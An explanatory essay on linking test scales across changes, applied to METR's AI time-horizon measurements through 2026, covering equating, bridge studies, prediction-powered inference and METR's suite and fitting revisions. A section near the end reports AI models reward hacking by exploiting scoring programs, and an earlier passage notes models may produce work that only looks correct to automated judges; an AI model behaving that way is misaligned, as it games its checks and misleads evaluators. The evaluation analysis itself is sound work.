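This scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. A technical report from the testing organisation ACT makes this point about a version of the formula that allows for guessing. So if an evaluator fits two suites separately, an ability of 2 on one has no fixed relation to an ability of 2 on the other.

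Shared tasks supply the relation. Suppose three shared tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and 0, 2 and 4 on the new one. The conversion that lines them up is:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = 0.5\,\theta_{\text{new}} - 1$$

A model with an ability of 5 on the new scale has an ability of 1.5 on the old one. The evaluator can also fit all the results at once and require each shared task to have the same difficulty and slope in both suites. Shared models can fix the scale too, because a model's ability has to be the same on both suites. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on models that have been tested on several benchmarks.

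School testing has the longest experience with such links. Equating adjusts the scores on two forms of an exam so that they are interchangeable. Kolen's simplest method, mean equating, is an offset splice. Linear equating also matches the spread of the scores:

$$x_1 = \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,(x_2 - \bar{x}_2) + \bar{x}_1$$

In his example, the same pupils average 72 on Form 1, with a standard deviation of 9, and 77 on Form 2, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 87 on Form 2 corresponds to 82 on Form 1 by mean equating and 81 by linear equating. A score of 67 corresponds to 62 and 63 respectively. The two methods agree at the average and differ more towards the ends of the scale. The strongest AI models tend to score near the top end.

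Equating is harder when different groups take the two forms. In another of Kolen's examples, group A averages 72 on Form 1 and group B averages 77 on Form 2. On 20 questions that both groups answer, A gets 65% right and B gets 75%. If that 10-point gap holds on the full test, B should have beaten A by 10 points on equally difficult forms. It beat A by only 5, so Form 2 must be about 5 points harder. But Kolen then supposes that a standard statistical method puts B's advantage on the full test at 4 points, which would make Form 1 harder by a point. The conclusion reverses because the two calculations make different assumptions about how results on the 20 questions carry over to all 100.

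The shared tasks also need to be a small copy of the whole suite. Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of coding tasks and 80% of research tasks, and model B has the opposite strengths. On a suite with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. If three-quarters of the shared tasks are coding tasks, A gets 72.5% of them and B gets 77.5%, and B wrongly seems to be the stronger model. (The percentages are Kolen's, for two groups of pupils and two types of question.)

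The standard textbook, by Kolen and Brennan, describes at least nine methods for groups of different ability, and most have variants. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) compared 69 methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping forms, gave each form to a different simulated group, and compared the result with the relationship between the forms in the full data. Many methods performed about equally well, but some, including making no adjustment, were consistently worse than another method. A Rasch model, which gives all tasks the same slope, was one of the best with 100 or fewer candidates per form. More flexible models did best when there were 500 or more candidates and the groups differed in ability. AI evaluators often have only a few dozen AI models as candidates, so they have little reason to estimate a separate slope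 for every task.

### When shared tasks behave differently

A link through shared tasks fails if the tasks become easier or harder between the two tests. Moving a task to a new position in the test can change its difficulty, which was the worry with Florida's reading test. Kolen gives the further example of medical questions whose correct answer changes as knowledge advances. With AI tests, a shared task may also have entered the training data by the time a later model takes it. If so, the later model's scores on the shared tasks overstate its ability, and the chart overstates progress.

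If only a few shared tasks have changed, their shifts in difficulty stand out. Suppose two scales with the same unit are fitted separately, and the difficulties of five shared tasks differ between them by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.5. The average shift is 1.3, but without the last task it is 1.0, so an evaluator has good reason to investigate that task and perhaps drop it. This check can't detect a change that affects all the tasks equally, such as new software that makes each one easier by the same amount. The shifts would still agree, but the link would be wrong.

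When NAEP moved from paper to tablets, it did not expect its old questions to work exactly as they had on paper, so it gave the two versions to randomly equivalent samples of pupils and lined up the results. This method assumes that the two groups of pupils are equivalent, which random assignment can guarantee apart from chance, rather than that the questions work the same way in both formats. The OECD also assigned pupils at random to paper or computer in the field trial for PISA 2015, its international survey of 15-year-olds. It could use this design to link its financial literacy scale, but not to identify which individual questions were comparable.

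Testers call this kind of comparison a bridge study. Donoghue and Xu describe one for a change from one computer to another in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading at Grade 12*. NAEP gave slightly more than half of the pupils the old device so that it could continue the trend from those pupils alone if the devices were not comparable. Scores on the old device were 0.4 points higher in mathematics (standard error 0.6) and 0.5 points higher in reading (standard error 0.7). Neither difference was statistically significant, and NAEP went back to linking by shared questions, which made up 70% to 80% of the test. The mathematics result still allows a real difference of up to about 1.6 points, so it shows that any effect was small but does not rule one out.

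A bridge study is easier in one respect with AI models than with pupils. Pupils who take two tests may tire or benefit from practice, so testers have to vary the order to compensate. An AI model that starts each run afresh does neither, so the same model can take both versions of a test and serve as its own comparison.

### Blending across a seam

A forecaster can also let one method give way to another gradually. Weather services do this over the first few hours of a forecast, when they merge an extrapolation of recent radar images with a numerical model. The blended forecast at lead time *k* is:

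$$B(k) = w(k)\,S(k) + \bigl(1 - w(k)\bigr)\,L(k)$$

where *S* is the short-range method's answer, *L* the long-range method's, and the weight *w* falls from 1 to 0 over a window. The slope of the blend has three parts:

$$B' = w\,S' + (1 - w)\,L' + w'\,(S - L)$$

The first two parts of the blend's slope average the methods' own slopes, and the third comes entirely from the difference between their forecasts. Suppose the short-range method gives 20 at every lead time and the long-range method gives 26. If the weight moves steadily from the short-range to the long-range method over six months, the blend rises by 1 a month, although both forecasts are flat.

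Blending replaces the jump with a false slope by spreading the same disagreement over the blending window. A longer window makes the slope gentler but also longer. If the weight changes linearly, the forecast also has a kink at each end of the window. An S-shaped weight smooths out the kinks but makes the middle of the slope steeper, by 50% with the most common S-shaped curve.

The forecast for a fixed date drifts in the same way as the date approaches. In the earlier example, the forecast for December 2028 fell from 20 to 17 when it switched to the short-range model at 12 months. With a window from 15 months to 9, it falls by 0.5 a month between September 2027 and March 2028. This may mislead people more than a single drop would, because six small cuts in a row look like a response to events.

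Blending can still improve accuracy. If two unbiased methods have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is about 30% smaller than that of either method alone. The false slope then comes only from noise. If one method is consistently higher, blending works better after the offset is removed. The offset can be estimated from dates for which both methods have made forecasts and the outcome is known.

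### Combining a cheap test with an expensive one

Splicing and blending pass from one method to another. An evaluator may instead want to use two methods at once, such as an automated test on many tasks and an expert study on a few. Suppose the cheap test passes a model's work on 62% of 1,000 tasks. On 50 separate tasks, the experts pass 48% and the cheap test 60%. The difference estimator corrects the large cheap result by the gap on the 50 tasks:

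$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{c}_N + (\bar{e}_n - \bar{c}_n) = 0.62 + (0.48 - 0.60) = 0.50$$

The same sum can be written as 0.48 + (0.62 − 0.60), which is the experts' result raised by 0.02 because the cheap test suggests that the 50 tasks were a little harder than the 1,000.

If both sets of tasks are random draws from the same collection, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the cheap test is. People who run simulations have long used this estimator, which they call a control variate, usually when they know the average of the cheap measure exactly. *Sim2Val* (2025) gives the version that estimates this average from many cheap runs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that require no assumptions about the AI system that supplies the predictions.

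A bad cheap test does make the estimate noisier. If *σ*<sub>c</sub> and *σ*<sub>e</sub> are the standard deviations of the cheap and expensive results across tasks, and *ρ* is their correlation, the variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_c^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_e\sigma_c}{n}$$

The expensive results alone have a variance of $\sigma_e^2/n$. The combination beats them only when:

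$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_c}{2\sigma_e}\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

In the example the threshold is about 0.51, which means that the two tests have to agree on about three-quarters of the tasks. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by giving the cheap results a weight *λ*, which it chooses from the data:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{e}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{c}_N - \bar{c}_n), \qquad \lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_c}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

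A weight of 0 leaves out the cheap test, and a weight of 1 gives the plain difference estimator. The table shows the standard errors for two levels of agreement on the 50 tasks.

| Agreement | Experts alone | Difference estimator | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 tasks | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| 34 of 50 tasks | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.066 |

With agreement on 40 tasks and the best weight, the 1,000 cheap results are worth about 29 more expert results. More of them would hardly help. A million cheap results would be worth about 31, because the correlation sets a limit:

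$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

With 50 tasks the weight is itself uncertain, so the real gain will be somewhat smaller than the formula suggests.

The lower row of the table is realistic for some current uses. Evaluators often use a language model instead of people to judge other models' answers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had also compared, and it agreed with them 68.34% of the time. The paper trains a classifier to find the comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people, in order to use its verdicts there. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) used control variates to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

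Treating the cheap results as if they were expensive ones is much worse than ignoring them. In the example, the estimate would be 0.62 with a standard error of 0.015, and its interval would lie well above the estimate of 0.50. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the same mistake in planning leads researchers to collect too few expensive labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with an older approach, which treats the judge as a faulty instrument and corrects for its error rates. Suppose that on the 50 tasks the cheap test passed 22 of the 24 answers that the experts passed, and 8 of the 26 that they failed. If *p* is the true pass rate, the cheap pass rate should be:

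$$0.62 = \frac{22}{24}\,p + \frac{8}{26}\,(1 - p)$$

This gives *p* = 0.51, close to the 0.50 from the difference estimator. The error-rate correction still works if the 50 tasks contain an unusual share of failures, provided that the judge's error rate on good answers is the same in both sets, and so is its error rate on bad answers. The difference estimator doesn't require this, but it does require a random sample.

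Evaluators can easily violate that condition. They may send the experts the answers that look most interesting, or choose the next comparison based on earlier results. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that evaluators do neither. The paper develops a method for ranking models when earlier votes influence which models are compared next. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the automated predictions must not come from a system trained on the same labelled cases. If an evaluator tunes an automated judge on the 50 expert verdicts and then measures its error on the same verdicts, the judge looks more accurate than it is and the interval is too narrow.

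An evaluator who finds a gap of −0.12 for one AI model may subtract 0.12 from the next model's automated score and skip the expert study. This assumes that the automated test overrates both models by the same amount. The variance formula covers only chance in the choice of tasks, so it doesn't account for any difference in bias between the models. A newer model may be better at producing work that looks correct to an automated judge, in which case the correction is too small and the new model's corrected score is too high.

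### More than two levels of depth

Multilevel Monte Carlo extends the difference estimator to a ladder of methods. Giles and Szpruch (2012), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for applications in finance*, trace it to work by Heinrich in 2001 and to a method of Giles's for simulating the paths of prices, which he published in 2008. A simulation with a few large time steps is cheap and rough, and one with many small steps is expensive and accurate. If $P_0$ is the roughest version and $P_L$ the most accurate, then:

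$$E[P_L] = E[P_0] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E[P_\ell - P_{\ell-1}]$$

The intermediate averages cancel, so the sum is exact. Estimating each difference separately reduces the total cost when neighbouring levels mostly agree, because their difference then varies little and a few samples are enough at the most expensive levels. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) shows that, for a given budget, the best number of samples at each level is proportional to $\sqrt{V_\ell / C_\ell}$, where $V_\ell$ is the variance of one sample of the difference and $C_\ell$ is the cost of that sample.

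For an AI evaluation, the levels might be an automated score, a short human review and a full expert study. Take these invented figures and a target standard error of 0.05:

| | Variance | Cost per task | Tasks needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated score | 0.24 | $1 | 1,272 | $1,272 |
| Review minus automated score | 0.16 | $25 | 208 | $5,200 |
| Expert study minus review | 0.04 | $400 | 26 | $10,400 |

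The total is about $16,900, whereas expert studies alone would need 96 tasks and cost $38,400. Most of the saving depends on the middle level, the review. If the review agreed with the experts no better than the automated score did, it would add cost without reducing the variability of the expensive difference, the one between expert study and review. Both levels in each difference also have to be run on the same tasks, so an evaluator can't build the estimate afterwards from three unrelated studies.

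### Including the link in the published interval

An adjusted score contains the error of the adjustment. For a comparison across a seam, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{new} - \text{adjusted old}) = s_{\text{new}}^2 + s_{\text{old}}^2 + s_{\text{link}}^2$$

Suppose a new model leads an old one by 7 points, each score has a standard error of 2, and the link has a standard error of 3. Without the link's error, the 95% interval for the lead is 1.5 to 12.5 points. With it, the interval is −1 to 15 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

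NAEP includes this link error term when it compares tablet results with earlier paper results. In NCES's *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment*, the size of the term depends on the score. This is reasonable for any link that stretches a scale as well as shifting it, because a small error in the stretch has a larger effect on scores far from the average of the overlap. Weak early models and the strongest recent ones should therefore have the largest link errors. When PISA changed its methods in 2015, the OECD left past results unchanged and similarly added the uncertainty from the change to its significance tests for trends.

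The link error differs from ordinary noise because all the old scores share it. If the offset is 3 points too high, every old model's score is 3 points too high, and averaging over twenty of them doesn't reduce the error. An offset error doesn't affect comparisons between two old models, and *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, on an international reading survey, notes that linking error is irrelevant within one round of testing. Just widening the error bar on every old score is therefore misleading, because it makes the old models look harder to tell apart than they are and hides the possibility that the whole older series is too high or too low.

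Resampling correctly accounts for uncertainty in the link. The evaluator redraws the overlap models and tasks at random with replacement, recomputes the link, adjusts the whole series with it, and repeats this many times. The old scores move together in each repetition, so the spread of any estimate, such as a doubling time, includes the link's uncertainty. This works badly with three overlap models, because there are only ten different ways to redraw them. In that case, it is better to report the result under several plausible links.

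### Links that no method can repair

If two tests share no questions and no test-takers, the data contain no information about how to link them. In Kolen's example, the average score on a 40-question test rises from 27 to 30 between two years, with different questions and different pupils each year. The second form may be 3 points easier, the pupils may be 3 points better, or some combination of the two may explain the rise, and a larger sample would not settle which. The evaluator can only assume a range for the difference in difficulty. If the forms differ by at most 2 points either way, the pupils improved by between 1 and 5 points. The width of that range comes from judgement, so a confidence interval cannot replace it.

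An overlap between two tests doesn't help if they measure different things. In *Evaluating Common Item Blocks*, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker call equating the strongest type of linking because it joins two forms of the same exam, and they count links between different assessments as weaker. Equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. The OECD says the change in PISA mathematics results from 2018 to 2022 partly reflects how pupils did on the skills that the newer test emphasises.

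A close fit among the overlap models is weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing. Suppose three successive models score 30, 40 and 50 on self-contained coding problems and 20, 30 and 40 on realistic research work. Subtracting 10 from the coding score gives the research score exactly, but this may be only because the models improved at both over the same period. A later model trained mainly on coding problems might score 70 on them, which predicts 60 on the research work, and get only 45. An evaluator can look for this problem by fitting the link without the newest model and then predicting that model's research score, but the check can reveal it only once a model has improved more on one test than the link predicts.

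## The time-horizon series across METR's task suites

Each version of METR's task suite combines several collections of tasks, and the trend line METR published in January 2026 combines results from two versions of the suite.

### How test results become a time horizon

The measure depends on a regularity that METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*: how long a task takes human experts is a strong predictor of whether a model will complete it. AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. This is why METR can use an S-shaped curve that predicts success from task length alone. Solving the curve's formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, where *h* is again the 50% time horizon and *β* the steepness:

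$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{50\%} = h, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which gives a success curve with a steepness of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, a 91% chance for a 15-minute task and a 37% chance for a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR has no data on the part of the curve below 37%.

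METR chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed results as likely as possible, by maximising:

$$\sum_{t} w_t\,\bigl[S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t)\log(1 - p_t)\bigr]$$

For each task *t*, *p* is the chance of success that the curve predicts, and *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded, typically out of eight. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the older models' figures, but changing the tasks can change all of them.

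### Three collections in one suite

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), contains 66 very short software tasks called SWAA, five research tasks of about eight hours from RE-Bench, and 157 tasks from HCAST, which cover the middle of the range of task lengths and much of the top. The original suite (TH1) drew on the same three collections. METR needed all three because its chart starts with GPT-2. GPT-3.5 could manage tasks of about 30 seconds, according to Lee, so it would have scored zero on a suite of hour-long tasks. A suite of only 30-second tasks could not distinguish today's models.

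A single curve has to fit all three collections, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. In its March post, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and almost doubles the 80% horizon.

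### The change of suite in January 2026

The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR noted in its February progress report. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept. For 26 of those, it revised the human completion time, which can change a model's horizon even if the model's results stay the same. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, or 45% of the new suite.

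The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But the share of these long tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people fell from 43% (six of 14) to 16% (five of 31).

METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. These are the changes it listed, in minutes:

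| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally fall inside the old 95% intervals, so the change for any one model looks unremarkable. But estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. The gaps between neighbouring models also changed. On the old suite, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version, but on the new suite the two are almost level. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5.

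Fithian's refit suggests why GPT-4's estimated horizon could fall by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both estimates lie in the range where he found the difficulty curve nearly flat. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate, or in which tasks the suite includes, can shift its horizon by a large factor, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that METR had greatly overrated the model.

### New tasks or new software

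METR changed the software that runs the tests at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both systems. The horizons are again in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
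| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching away from Vivaria made almost no difference on the new tasks, but on the old tasks it cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third and o3's by 17%. METR also compared each model's scores task by task, which is more sensitive than comparing two wide intervals because differences in task difficulty cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three models in that comparison showed no significant difference.

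The effects of tasks and software therefore depend on which we change first. If we change o3's tasks first, the tasks raise its horizon by 23% and the software then raises it by another 3%. If we change the software first, it lowers the horizon by 17% and the tasks then raise it by 53%. In either order the horizon goes from 94 minutes to 119 and the tasks account for most of the change, which supports METR's view that the software's share was relatively small. This is less clear for GPT-4o, because in one of the two orders the software accounts for most of the fall in its horizon.

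The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was run on the new tasks using the old software, Vivaria, so the new software cannot explain the 35% fall in its estimated time horizon.

### The stitched trend

To extend the trend back to 2019, METR joined the TH1 values of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the TH1.1 values of later models without adjusting either. METR's figures for this "stitched" trend and for the shorter periods are:

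| Models released | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

It may seem impossible for growth to be faster since 2023 and unchanged over the whole period. An invented example with three models shows how it can happen. Count each model's horizon in doublings above the first model's:

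| | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| New suite | (0, not re-tested) | 7 | 12.25 |

On the old suite, the horizon doubles every six months throughout. The new suite lowers the middle model's horizon by a full doubling and raises the last model's by a quarter of a doubling. This shortens the doubling time between those two models to 4.6 months, but the best-fitting straight line through all three points still gives a doubling time of exactly six months. The middle model's date is close to the average, so its horizon has little effect on the slope of that line. It has a large effect on the growth rate between the last two models because it is the starting point.

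METR's changes follow the same pattern. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, while those of the recent models rose by 0.1 to 0.6. The slope stayed the same, but the line fits less well because the points now curve away from it, and METR reports that the stitched trend is slightly less linear. The set of record-setting models also changed, from 17 to 11, so the match to within a day is partly luck.

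The unchanged doubling time of 196 days also depends on the early models' estimates staying the same. If the first model's estimate in the example had also halved, the long-run doubling time would have dropped from 6 months to 5.5. There is some reason to expect the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 to change less than GPT-4's, because all the added tasks came from HCAST and a model that can manage only half a minute of work would fail nearly all of them. Still, this is an assumption, and METR says it cannot directly compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period.

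The change from 165 to 131 days shortens the doubling time by 21% and raises the speed of progress by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year. METR describes progress as "20% more rapid", but that figure corresponds to the shortening of the doubling time.

Two of the models are enough to show what mixing suites does. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4:

| Values used | From | To | Days per doubling |
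|---|---|---|---|
| Both from TH1 | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 159 |
| Both from TH1.1 | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 109 |
| GPT-4 from TH1, GPT-5 from TH1.1 | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 138 |

The mixed result describes neither suite, because it includes the rise in GPT-5's figure but not the fall in GPT-4's. Two points are enough to illustrate this problem but not to estimate the trend. The doubling time would be 161 days if GPT-4 were at the top of its TH1.1 interval and GPT-5 at the bottom of its own, and 78 days if those positions were reversed.

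### A faster trend or a different suite

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the January update as confirmation that progress had sped up. Its author uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold on the earlier trend. The author had considered the first signs of a speed-up speculative because they were based on six data points.

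METR instead thinks the change probably arose because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different underlying trend. It considers this natural when an evaluator updates its tasks without rigid selection criteria. It also thinks the new suite is enough of an improvement to justify the slight change in what it measures.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison stays within one suite. On TH1, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, so the tenfold growth did not come from the new tasks. The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89, which raised estimated growth from about 10 to about 17 times a year, and METR's explanation applies to that change. Someone who trusts the new suite more may well prefer 89 days as an estimate of how fast AI had been improving.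 But the models were the same under both suites, so the revision is not evidence that AI began to improve faster in January.

The post acknowledges that the speed-up could be an artefact of METR's tasks, which are mostly coding, and compares it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This is good evidence for a real acceleration around then, but it doesn't help to choose between doubling times of 109 and 89 days.

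The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that the difference may still be more than noise. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, we would expect their results to be closer together than the interval implies.

### The correction of March 2026

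The next revision came from the curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a penalty on steepness, a technique called regularisation that stops a fit from following noise too closely. Instead of maximising only the likelihood, the software maximised:

$$10 \times (\text{weighted log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. The effect on the horizon depends on where the model's data are. If a strong model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at 9 hours with a steepness of 1, and at 15.6 hours with a steepness of 0.8. If a weak model succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 6.7 minutes to 3.8.

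The mistake therefore raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and tended to lower the weakest models', which made progress look faster than it was. Correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction also generally raised 80% horizons, because a steeper curve keeps the 80% point closer to the 50% point. METR corrected the figures for every model, so the revised chart has no artificial jump at March 2026. A false change can still appear if someone compares a figure copied in February with one from April.

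### Opus 4.6 near the end of the suite

METR found the mistake when the strongest models were close to the limit of what its tasks could measure, where small decisions affect the estimates most. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and he could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

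METR's March post tries several reasonable changes to the calculation. For the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 they give:

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12 hours |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

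To compare the curves, METR predicted the results on each family of tasks from the results on the others. The version with the same steepness for every model predicted best. This supports an estimate closer to 8 hours than to 12, although several other versions, including the published one, were roughly tied with each other.

METR suspects that the drop in the private-task result just reflects the influence of a small number of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. On one of these, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% with Opus 4.5 to 86–100% with Opus 4.6. These gains could come from having seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems, which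 make up most of RE-Bench.

The noise adjustment deals with errors in the task lengths. If the lengths contain errors, the tasks recorded as longest will tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, and models will get too much credit for completing them. Because METR can't remove these errors, it estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, refitted the curve 200 times for each level of added noise, and measured how much the horizon changed. Adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by about 57% on the fitted trend. If the trend also holds in reverse, removing the existing noise should lower the horizon by 36%. Individual runs varied from no change to a rise of 150%, and METR warns against relying on the adjusted numbers.

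According to the same analysis, noise hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The overestimate would therefore apply only to the newest points and create an artificial acceleration at the end of the series. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 36% fall in the horizon equals about 84 days of progress.

Other corrections would raise the figures. METR uses only the times of people who completed a task, and its March post leaves failed attempts for later work. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. So most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% horizon, but they don't show that the true figure is lower. All of them give estimates within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

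In Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that METR takes its human times from an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. A bias that is the same on every task would change the hours on the chart but not its slope. The objection is more serious when the task suite changes, because a different group may have timed the new tasks, or no one may have timed them.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, some commentators thought the model had broken the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite has plenty of room left if the required success rate is 80% or 95% instead of 50%. He is right that the 80% horizon is much further from the end of the suite, at about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. But it depends at least as much on the choice of curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternative curves METR tried lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised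 the 80% horizon by up to 100%. As for 95%, METR argues that very high success rates are hard to measure, since a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort it.

### Attempts that cheat

A model can also pass a task by exploiting its scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores. Some of the tasks METR removed or rewrote in January had been easy to exploit.

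The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In an invented case, a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Assume a steepness of 0.6, and a curve that passes through the resulting success rate at eight hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 4 hours |
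| Attempt left out | 57% | 13 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 33 hours |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model does under its instructions. It may understate what the model could do, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the model would have done as well on it as on its other attempts, which is optimistic if models tend to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Changing from one rule to the other creates a break in the series, even if the tasks, the software and the curve-fitting method stay the same.

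### The update of November 2026

METR's current chart dates from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published the update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

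A doubling time of 3.6 months can look fast or slow depending on the earlier figure it is compared with. Both Faisal and Newsroom America state that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, which would make the new figure a slight acceleration. But the trend that METR published in March 2025 had a doubling time of about seven months, so by that comparison the pace has almost doubled. TH1.1 gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and 3.6 months is a slowdown from the 2.9-month figure. A doubling time reported without its starting date and task suite can therefore be read as either an acceleration or a slowdown.

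The level of the time horizon raises the same difficulty. A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in the spring, but that ratio includes any difference between the suites as well as the difference between Astra and Opus 4.6. Running Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would solve the problem for these two models, but running Astra on the old tasks would not, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on them unreliable. Any correction based on weaker models must therefore be extrapolated beyond the range in which the two suites can be compared.

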